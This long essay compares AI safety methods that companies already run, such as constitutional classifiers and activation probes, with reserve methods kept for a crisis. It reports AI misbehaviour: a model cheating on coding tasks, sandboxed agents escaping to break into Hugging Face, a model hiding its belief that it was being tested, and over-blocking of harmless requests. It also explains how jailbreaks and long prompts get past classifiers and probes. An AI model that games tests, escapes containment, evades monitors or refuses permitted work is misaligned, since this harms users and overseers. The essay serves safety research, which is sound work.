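# Deployed and never-deployed AI safety methods: the gap in maturity and trust

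## Deployed and undeployed safety methods, maturity and trust

AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to catch and contain the harm when they don't. Someone joining the field for a few years could improve a technique that AI companies already use, such as the filters that screen requests to a chatbot. Or they could prepare one that companies would refuse today because it is slow or expensive or makes the product worse, expecting companies to want it after a disaster.

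Research teams also have to choose between ambitious long-term goals and work that they can use or test sooner. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out what the network is computing. For a long time, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was a complete account of how such networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress on today's models.

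### Terms

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended, or for detecting and limiting harm when it does not. Nearly every such method requires extra computing, adds delay, causes some requests to be refused, or reduces capability. For example, customers pay for strong coding ability, but attackers can use it to break into computers, so a developer that withholds it to prevent attacks gives up part of what it sells.

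A deployed method is a safety method that a company applies to real models during actual training or use, not only in experiments. A reserve method is one that researchers have studied but no company has deployed, and that its supporters expect companies to adopt after a crisis. Reserve methods are usually costly. A technique that nobody uses because it does not work, and that nobody expects to use later, is a failed idea rather than a reserve method.

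Supporters of reserve methods usually picture the crisis as a warning shot, an incident that shows a serious danger from AI without causing irreversible catastrophe. According to *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, some people use the phrase loosely as a synonym for "warning sign", which covers any event that raises concern about a risk to humanity's survival.

An incident can meet the definition without anyone acting on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build human-level AI as a game between a leader and a follower, predicts that a warning shot alone would change little. In the model, a disaster harms both players equally, so a higher estimate of that harm doesn't change how a developer compares leading with following. The race changes only if the incident is severe enough to bring in outside rules, such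 as liability for damage, that alter the payoffs. The prediction depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

### The methods that serve as examples

Two of the methods shape a model during training. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards highly rated answers. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this method well established but adds that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. Training on written principles relies less on individual ratings. Developers write a document about how the model should behave, and a model judges answers against it to produce the training signal.

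Other methods monitor a model while it runs. Input and output classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are separate models that read what a user sends or what the main model is about to return, and block dangerous material. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity to flag a given kind of content or behaviour. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how to build one. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats, records which neurons are active and how strongly, and averages the results. The average defines a direction in the space of possible activity, and when later activity points the same way, the model is probably processing something about cats. For safety, the researcher could use texts about deception instead. The post calls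 this "the dumbest possible technique", but OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, before a reviewing model and an investigating agent, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a monitor, usually another model, to check the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. The method works only as long as models write out the important reasoning, and they may not always do so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

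Interpretability includes probes and far more ambitious work. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, pairs two language models. The first describes a model's internal activity in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

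In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification on every input the specification covers. Engineers formally verify some computer chips and cryptographic software. For a large language model, the first obstacle is writing the specification, because nobody has yet expressed "behaves as intended" as a mathematical statement.

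### A ladder of deployment

The division between deployed and undeployed methods is coarse. A method that one team has piloted for a month differs a lot from one that exists only as a proposal, though neither is in routine use. Aerospace engineers have had a finer scale for decades. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and in the 1990s the agency settled on the nine levels that it and much of industry still use.

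NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists what a technology needs to complete each level. Level 1 requires only a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research. From level 4 on, engineers need documented test results that agree with their predictions, so a device that works for unforeseen reasons does not qualify. The tests move from the laboratory to increasingly realistic settings, and by level 7 a prototype has to run in the actual operating environment. Level 9 requires documented results from a real mission.

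Maturing a technology takes time. NASA's example of fast progress is the chevron, the saw-toothed edge on some jet engine nozzles that reduces noise, which went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years. Software can move faster than hardware, but the example gives some idea of how long a project started after a disaster might take.

Machine learning fits the scale imperfectly because a model that does well in the laboratory can get worse in unpredictable ways when its inputs change. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2021) addresses this with a version in which each level ends in a formal review. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) keeps nine levels and ranks a system mainly by the setting in which its evidence was gathered: the laboratory for levels 1 to 4, realistic or simulated conditions for levels 5 and 6, and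 real operation for levels 7 to 9. Level 9 requires the operator to launch the system, watch for declining performance, and have a process for retraining or feedback.

The rules for assigning a level are strict. Plans don't count, and a doubtful case gets the lower level. A small test on ten graduate theses illustrates why. A language model that applied an earlier AI version of the scale in one pass gave them an average level of 6.2, against 4.5 from the new system. The language model put one thesis at level 7, which means a prototype in real operation, because the algorithm had reconstructed a single physical object with a real camera. Without expert ratings to compare against, the test can't settle which score is right, but student projects are rarely that close to deployment.

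For safety methods, five rungs are enough:

| Rung | Readiness levels | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1–2 | Researchers have described the method and perhaps tried it on toy data |
| Laboratory test | 3–6 | The method works in experiments, at best under realistic conditions |
| Trial on a real system | 7–8 | A company has tried it on a model that it uses or means to release |
| Routine use | 9 | The company runs it continually and maintains it |
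| Use that others depend on | no equivalent | Release decisions or other safeguards assume that it works |

Deployed methods are on the top two rungs. OpenAI's activation probes have reached at least routine use, while the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 was a trial on a real system. NASA's scale has no counterpart to the top rung because it measures what a technology has done, not how much anyone relies on it.

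### Maturity and trust

Maturity covers how well a method works at full scale, how much engineers know about its failures, what it costs, and whether the tools and people to run it exist. Trust is decision-makers' willingness to rely on the method. Trust is justified when the evidence supports it, but decision-makers can easily trust a method more or less than the evidence warrants. A method's position on the ladder is rough evidence of its maturity. Bengio and colleagues point out that the field has few shared measures of how mature its safeguards are or how well they perform in practice.

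Maturity and trust often go together. Training from human feedback has both, at least for getting chatbots to follow instructions. Researchers have catalogued its weaknesses, anyone can download datasets and training recipes for it, and companies build products on it.

A mature technology can also lack trust. Vasquez and colleagues describe work by Browne and colleagues, who interviewed defence experts and then built a readiness scale with minimum standards for, among other things, governance and "justified confidence". Some commercial AI systems at level 9 on NASA's readiness scale scored as low as level 1 on the new one. These were whole AI systems, not safety methods, but a safety method that works well for a chatbot company could also score low when a defence ministry assesses it.

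Trusting an immature method is more dangerous than distrusting a mature one. Sandboxes, sealed environments for running untested software, have a long record with ordinary programs but a short one with AI agents that can find new security flaws. OpenAI relied on them to contain agents during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

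Complete reverse-engineering of a large model has been neither mature nor much trusted. Astral Codex Ten describes how the early optimism faded by 2024–2025, as teams that mapped the same model got different maps and lie detectors built on such maps generally did no better than simpler techniques. Optimism may be returning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated, from preliminary audits of one open model, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this work important but thinks the excitement went well beyond what it justified.

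Even justified trust can turn out to be misplaced. In a joint statement on cryptography (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". By that standard, people had good reason to trust these systems, but the weaknesses had always been there, and no attacker this capable had tried to break the systems before.

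Safety methods have the same problem, since the models they are meant to control keep improving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims at odds with what the developer intended, is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

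### Two hard cases

Suppose a company runs classifiers to stop its users from getting help with weapons, and a researcher proposes using the same classifiers to stop an AI agent from sabotaging the company's own research. The classifiers are a deployed method only for the first job. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* lowers proven technology from readiness level 9 to level 5, at least at first, when engineers move it into a different design or environment. Further analysis may bring it back up to 6 or 7 if the new setting is similar enough to the old one. A major redesign lowers the level further. In NASA's example, an improved fuel cell starts again at level 1 while the original stays at 9.

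The classifiers probably fall somewhere in between. The software that feeds them text and alerts the staff needs almost no change, but the classifiers have to recognise something new, and their opponent is now the model itself. NASA rates a system by its least ready part, so the unproven recognition sets the level for the whole system. Any claim that a method is "deployed" therefore needs to name the risk it is deployed against. A crisis can also count as a new environment, even for a method that keeps its old job. Carry-over is how well a method's record under ordinary conditions predicts its performance under crisis conditions, and the readiness ladder does not measure it.

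The other awkward case is a method that a company runs but does not rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their autoencoders' findings in the Claude audit against independent methods before accepting them. Lindsey writes that tools which translate internal activity into text now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such tools count as deployed, on the rung of routine use. The company learns how they fail and trains people to run them, which is most of what maturity requires, but it does not learn what happens when everything else has missed a problem and the decision depends on these tools alone.

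Those who favour work on deployed methods argue that a method gets the corrections, tools and skilled staff it needs through use, and that one kept in reserve may be unfinished and untrusted when a crisis comes. Those who favour reserve methods argue that research aimed at adoption tends towards easy, shallow fixes that fail when the stakes are high.

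## The case for methods in use: practice improves them

The argument for working on deployed methods has three premises:

- Running a safety method on real models improves it.
- A method that nobody runs improves much more slowly, and may get worse as people forget how to operate it.
- A crisis leaves too little time to catch up.

If all of these hold, a reserve method will work less well when a company needs it than it was designed to. Suppose a deployed method stops 80% of attacks today, and a reserve method would stop 95% if it worked as intended. Two years of corrections might raise the deployed method to 90%. The reserve method, switched on in a hurry, might stop only 60% in its first month because of faults nobody has had a chance to find. These figures are made up, and with different ones the reserve method would still stop more attacks, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much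 practice helps. The argument also assumes that corrections made in ordinary use still help in a crisis.

### The argument at Anthropic

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After testing Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model needed these protections, so it switched them on.

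Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for activating the protections early. The company wanted to be able to apply them before they became necessary, and it wanted to start on the several rounds of refinement it expected to need. In its announcement, Anthropic added that operating under the new standard would help it find unexpected problems.

Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) judged that ASL-3 had been feasible at reasonable cost and said it had kept improving the safeguards since. It was less optimistic about the stricter levels it had once planned. These might be impossible for one company to reach alone, and starting early helps only with methods that a company is able to put into use.

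Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns the same idea into a general strategy for early AI systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. Its premise is that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training run will produce a model with the intended aims, so developers should rely on trial and error. They train a model, audit it with many largely independent methods, and look for the cause when an audit finds a warning sign. Then they rewind the training, change it and try again. They also keep monitoring the model after release. For example, audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

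In this strategy, no single audit has to be reliable, but the developer needs about half a dozen, each built to the standard of a serious production effort. That rules out methods that exist only as papers. The essay acknowledges that repeating the loop gradually selects for models that evade the audits, and that the approach will probably start failing once systems reason much better than people do.

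In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, expects AI systems that can do alignment research to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, so that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Leike's evidence includes automated audits, in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on these than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Some extra training data brought the measured rate of one type of failure, harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, to essentially zero. Leike adds that this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

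Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work in December 2025, goes further in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, arguing that alignment has turned out easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from each failure. This requires that no new model gains a decisive advantage before its faults come to light. Garriga-Alonso thinks none will, because new models need so much capital and progress has been smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. I think this is also the weakest point of Leike's version, because if capabilities jump, even a safeguard with years of daily use will be untested on models that capable.

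### What use supplies that a laboratory does not

A company that deploys a safety method has to keep revising it, because attackers adapt and the models change, whereas researchers often stop when the paper is finished. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how this works for its classifiers. When someone reports a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, a language model writes many variations on it, and engineers retrain the classifier on them.

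Anthropic tested this routine on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training on variations of the earlier half of the prompts cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting it into production could take days. False alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which the next round would have to address. Any laboratory with the same stored prompts could have run this test, but it would not have a continuing supply of new attacks, or customers who complain about the false alarms.

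Real traffic also makes measurements much more precise. If a classifier wrongly refuses one harmless conversation in 2,000, a test on 5,000 conversations would find two or three such refusals, too few to distinguish it from a classifier with twice the error rate. A popular chatbot handles enough conversations to distinguish them quickly.

Real users send things that researchers did not train for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind adapted activation probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. If a probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and takes the average, a long prompt can hide a harmful passage. Say a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +4 per token and everything else scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +1.5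 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage leaves the average at about −0.98 and the probe misses it. The team's new designs use the highest-scoring token or short stretch instead of the average. Training on long prompts would have given similar results at over ten times the cost.

This feedback is lopsided, though, because users complain about wrongful refusals, while someone who gets dangerous help from a model has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic tries to make up for this with slower, more accurate monitors that review conversations afterwards, and with rewards for people who report jailbreaks, but it still learns about false alarms more easily than about misses.

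Deployment also tests the software around a method. A classifier in a paper needs a dataset and a script, but one in a product has to read the answer while the model is writing it, behave the same way on every platform where customers can reach the model, and make exceptions for vetted biologists. Mistakes in this software can make a good classifier ineffective. During the first big red-teaming exercise on Anthropic's classifiers, one report looked like a complete success for the attacker until the company traced it to a fault in the surrounding software. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, conclude from several such bugs that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement.

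Finally, use produces people who know how to run the method, though the evidence for this is thinner. The same paper's list of contributions credits three people with developing the probes, three with the other new classifiers, and fifteen with infrastructure and monitoring. Two of the fifteen also worked on the probes, but a laboratory that only wanted to publish the idea would have had little reason to hire most of them. About half of the paper's 29 authors had also worked on the first version.

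### Constitutional Classifiers, version by version

Anthropic's classifiers are probably the best-documented case of a safety method that improved around its deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model generates examples of both, and the classifiers learn from them. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, and the output classifier can cut an answer off partway.

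The prototype was very hard to jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it close to useless as a product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range. No technique described in the 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

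The same paper presents an updated version. The team added many more permitted topics, varied the training examples, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. The new version needed 23.7% more compute than running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the work, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

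When the team applied the new recipe to the prototype's full range of topics (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, a 25-fold improvement on the prototype's 44%. The updated system had a lower rate of 0.38%, but this isn't directly comparable with the prototype's rate because the updated system covered only chemical weapons.

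In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons online for a week and asked the public to break it, partly to gather data before deploying the method. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers that went into production with Opus 4 that May were smaller, were meant to raise fewer false alarms, and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the demo suggested.

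Cunningham and colleagues then found vulnerabilities in that generation of classifiers. Their first fix was a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together, which was harder to beat but needed 50% more computing. Next they tried a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one. In the final version, an activation probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe adds almost no computing because it reuses activity that the main model produces anyway.

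| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Final version, January 2026 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The reduction in computing is large whichever baseline one uses. The paper's 40-fold figure compares the final version with the single classifier, which used the most computing of the four. Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to computing. This roughly agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the old 23.7% is 0.8%.

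Refusals fell by about a third, much less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The final system's rate was 0.05% over a month of shadow deployment, in which it judged real traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic in production, and the two designs in between refused even less than the final one. Anthropic gets 87% by comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the sample of 5,000 conversations.

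I'd guess that the final version is more robust than the last generation, but the evidence for this is far weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the last generation's rate, they would have found between three and four weaknesses in the same number of queries. But a simple Poisson calculation gives about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns, and experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

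Over-blocking returned with Claude Fable 5, a stronger model released in June 2026. It has the same hacking abilities as a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public, and the company set its filters strictly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a writer's question "What is protein?" was enough to switch the conversation to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut such switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests.

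Developers had been complaining too. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), one founder whose company routes requests between models said that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after the September update. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, and accepted that it would still block some harmless requests. Fewer interventions don't prove that a classifier has improved, since a looser threshold would also reduce them. But here ordinary users clearly found a fault that the company's testing before release had not removed.

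### Wright's law

The idea that practice improves a technology has a well-known quantitative form. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar curves for many products, with different rates. As a formula, the cost of the nth unit is

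C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where b sets the speed of learning. A 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32.

If the first unit costs $100 and each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%, the second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. After ten doublings, the total is 1,024 units and the unit cost is $100 × 0.8^10, or about $11, which is 89% less than the first. Early doublings come quickly because each doubling takes as much production as everything before it.

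Supporters of deployed methods use the curve to show what a reserve method lacks. The reserve method is at the far left, before any improvement from use, while its deployed rivals are far to the right. The unit of experience is probably a corrected version of the method rather than a conversation. If it were a conversation, a company with millions of users could take a reserve method through its first ten doublings within minutes of switching it on, and catching up in a crisis would be easy, which seems wrong. Corrected versions take longer because engineers have to notice a failure, understand it and release a new version, and a company can't produce the thousand or so versions needed for ten doublings in a week.

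The classifiers don't fit the curve well either. If traffic had stayed at its level in the first week of ASL-3 protection in May 2025, the cumulative total by the end of the year would have been about 32 times that week's traffic, which is five doublings. At a 20% reduction per doubling, the cost would have fallen to 33% of its starting level, but it fell to 3.5%. That would take fifteen doublings, and growing traffic would add only one or two to the five. Either the learning was extraordinarily fast or most of the saving came from something other than accumulated use.

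### Does use cause the improvement?

The main objection to Wright's law is that production experience may not be what lowers costs. Companies that sell more of a product also spend more on research, and the research may be what cuts the cost. Causation can also run the other way, because a product sells more when it gets cheaper. And some costs fall because materials, computers and general knowledge improve every year.

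These explanations are hard to separate because production usually rises over time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but a rule in which cost falls at a steady yearly rate did almost as well. *The Perils of the Learning Model* (William Nordhaus, 2014) shows that estimates that ignore other sources of progress will usually exaggerate the effect of experience.

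Data from the Second World War help with this problem. Governments ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because they needed them for the war, not because prices had fallen, and production rose and fell in ways that did not simply follow the calendar. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used these data in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. If that carries over to software, practice has a real and important effect, but its supporters should assume considerably lower learning rates than usual.

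Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik studied one industry, solar panels, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They found that public and private research was the most important cause of falling costs between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Learning on the production line contributed less. Still, they give a lot of credit to policies that enlarged the market, because a growing market gave companies a reason to do research and build larger factories.

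In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found a similar result at one chemicals company. Most cost savings came from research and small technical changes, and managers put that effort into products they expected to make in quantity. On this account, expected use lowers costs by encouraging research.

Direct learning does happen, though. Levitt, List and Syverson studied a car assembly plant in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013) and found that defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. A second shift of workers later started at nearly the level the first had reached. Most of the knowledge gained was apparently in the plant's equipment and procedures, with much less in individual workers. If the same holds for safety methods, tools and written procedures would be more valuable than veteran staff, at least for routine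 work.

### What the classifiers owed to use

The largest fall in refusals, from 44% to 1.74%, happened before Anthropic put the classifiers into production. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless training examples from contractors and used production traffic only to measure refusals and estimate costs. A company with no chatbot could have made the same improvements, though it would have had more trouble telling how well they worked.

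Anthropic found the weaknesses that prompted the 2026 redesign through adversarial testing, not ordinary customer use, and red-teamers will attack a prototype as readily as a product if someone pays them. The main ideas for reducing the compute needed were older. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades of classifiers back to 2001 and linear probes to 2016. Anthropic credits its probes to interpretability research, a field whose leading teams have only recently moved towards practical work.

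Part of the saving came from general progress. The updated second-stage classifier, built from a newer Claude model and run on better-optimised software, cut costs threefold on its own. Such progress corresponds to the trend over time in the wartime data, and it would also benefit a reserve method.

Use mainly contributed a reason to do the work. A method that adds 23.7% to the computing bill for a popular model is expensive every day, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this cost and the refusals had limited the earlier system. Without the prospect of running the classifiers on that much traffic, a company would probably not have paid for several redesigns and hundreds of thousands of red-teaming queries. This closely resembles the chemicals company, where expected production determined which products got the research.

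I think the premise that practice improves a method holds in a weaker form. Use attracted research and corrected some of its mistakes, as with Fable 5, but rarely supplied the ideas. The premise about disuse needs more revision, because ideas that help a reserve method can come from anywhere, including work on deployed methods. Somebody still has to adapt those ideas. Probes had been in the research literature for years, but neither Google nor Anthropic used the simplest version unchanged. Google had to redesign its probes for long prompts. Anthropic had to smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens and change how training weighted them, and its probes let through more attacks without these changes.

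## The case against: adoption favours cheap, shallow fixes

Anthropic paid for several redesigns of its classifiers because it expected to run them on a huge amount of traffic. Critics of work on deployed methods accept this explanation, and it worries them. If companies fund methods according to how much they expect to use them, their needs determine which safety problems get attention, and those needs may have little to do with the failures that could do the most damage.

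The critics make three complaints. The first, selection, is that companies prefer cheap methods that fix visible faults, so researchers who want their work adopted learn to choose problems with such fixes. The second, replacement, is that companies would have done much of this work without outside help. The third, false comfort, is that people feel safer than they should once the visible faults disappear, even though deeper faults remain.

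### Selection

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, has said he spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement to reduce risk", and on getting companies to raise their budgets a little. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes this in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Ngo grants that Shlegeris has thought hard about this strategy, but complains that most of the field no longer tries to do work that could solve misalignment. Other commenters reply that most of the world's progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk a lot without solving the whole problem.

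Adoption can favour cheap, shallow fixes even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safety methods. One cuts the rate at which its chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice from 1% to 0.2%, and adds 1% to the computing bill. The other would halve the chance that a future model sabotages the company's research, but it adds 20% to the bill, and no current test can show the benefit. A sensible manager picks the medical fix. Researchers notice which proposals succeed, and after a few years the field has many experts on visible faults and few on sabotage.

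The organisational theorist James March described the general problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining what an organisation already does, and exploration means searching for something new. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results will keep moving effort towards it, even if more exploration would be better in the long run.

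March illustrated part of this with a simulation in which reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value +1 or −1. Fifty people hold a belief about each fact (+1, −1 or no opinion). The organisation's official view, called its "code", starts with no opinions. In every round, people who disagree with the code about a fact switch to its view with a fixed probability. The code also moves towards the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than the code is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops.

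The organisation's knowledge ended up highest when people adopted the code's beliefs slowly and the code was updated quickly from theirs. If people conformed quickly, those with a correct but unusual belief often gave it up before it had entered the code, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. In another version, March replaced some people with newcomers. When people conformed quickly, moderate turnover helped because newcomers brought different beliefs, even though the average newcomer knew less than the person who had left.

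In AI safety, the code would be the methods that the large companies use, and fast conformity would be new researchers learning those methods because that is where the jobs are. March's model may even be too optimistic for this field. In the model, the code is updated to match people who are right about more facts, but nobody can check who is right about AI systems that do not exist yet, so a company will tend to learn from whoever does best on today's tests.

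March did not recommend exploration alone, because an organisation that only explores runs many experiments but ends up with undeveloped ideas and little skill at using any of them. Supporters of deployed methods make a similar criticism of reserve methods.

Solar power offers some evidence from real companies, because governments deliberately subsidised its deployment. *The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters, Schneider and Hoffmann, 2013) examines how these policies affected innovation. It compares case studies of nine solar module makers from around the world, whose technologies differed in maturity, and draws on interviews with 16 industry experts.

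They concluded that the growing market led companies to invest more in exploring new technologies in absolute terms. But companies with mature products also had a strong incentive to put resources into production and improving what they already sold, so the balance shifted towards exploitation. Companies with newer technologies could not learn as much from production. Strong market growth could therefore make it harder for new technologies to enter, and the researchers warned governments against locking in the established ones.

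A company can easily explore more while the balance between exploration and refinement gets worse. Suppose its research budget grows from $10 million to $30 million while the exploratory share falls from a half to a quarter. Spending on exploration rises from $5 million to $7.5 million, but spending on refinement rises from $5 million to $22.5 million. A rival technology then has to catch up with a product that is improving much faster.

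Nine case studies can make a mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how large its effect is. If the mechanism carries over to AI safety, adoption will probably widen the lead of the methods that companies already run rather than deprive deeper research of funding. Cheap methods also aren't necessarily shallow, since Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper to run while apparently getting harder to bypass.

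### Replacement

Companies have their own reasons to pay for safety. A chatbot that helps a poisoner, or an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers, can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. Even a company that cared only about profit would add to its safety budget until another dollar spent there earned no more than one spent making its models more capable.

Suppose a company reaches that point at $100 million a year, and a charity then funds $10 million of research on the problems the company was about to tackle. The company can use the results and cut its own spending to $90 million, which economists call crowding out. Total safety spending stays at $100 million, and the company may well spend the spare $10 million on capabilities.

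In practice the replacement is rarely complete. Outside researchers can publish work that helps companies with small safety teams. They can also be faster, and if they deliver in January a fix the company would have built by July, they have added six months of protection. Motives also matter, because a team that only has to improve a safety score may settle for hiding a problem, while someone worried about catastrophe would keep looking for the cause.

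A broader version of the argument includes governments and the public. Visible incidents make people worry, and the worry leads to spending and regulation, which reduce incidents until people relax. If effort tends to settle at the level where the visible danger seems under control, preventing minor incidents partly replaces the precautions they would have prompted. This problem mostly doesn't apply to work that has little effect on today's incidents, such as ambitious alignment research and methods for checking that countries are complying with a treaty.

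Followed strictly, this reasoning implies that survivable incidents should be allowed to happen, or at least that some safeguards should be kept out of use until models become dangerous enough to need them. That is very hard to accept, because incidents hurt people and nobody can be sure which ones will stay small. Holding safeguards back also requires someone to recognise when models have become dangerous, and to have the safeguards working by then. The incidents might not produce a useful response either. In the game-theoretic model of the race to build human-level AI, for example, a warning shot alone changes little.

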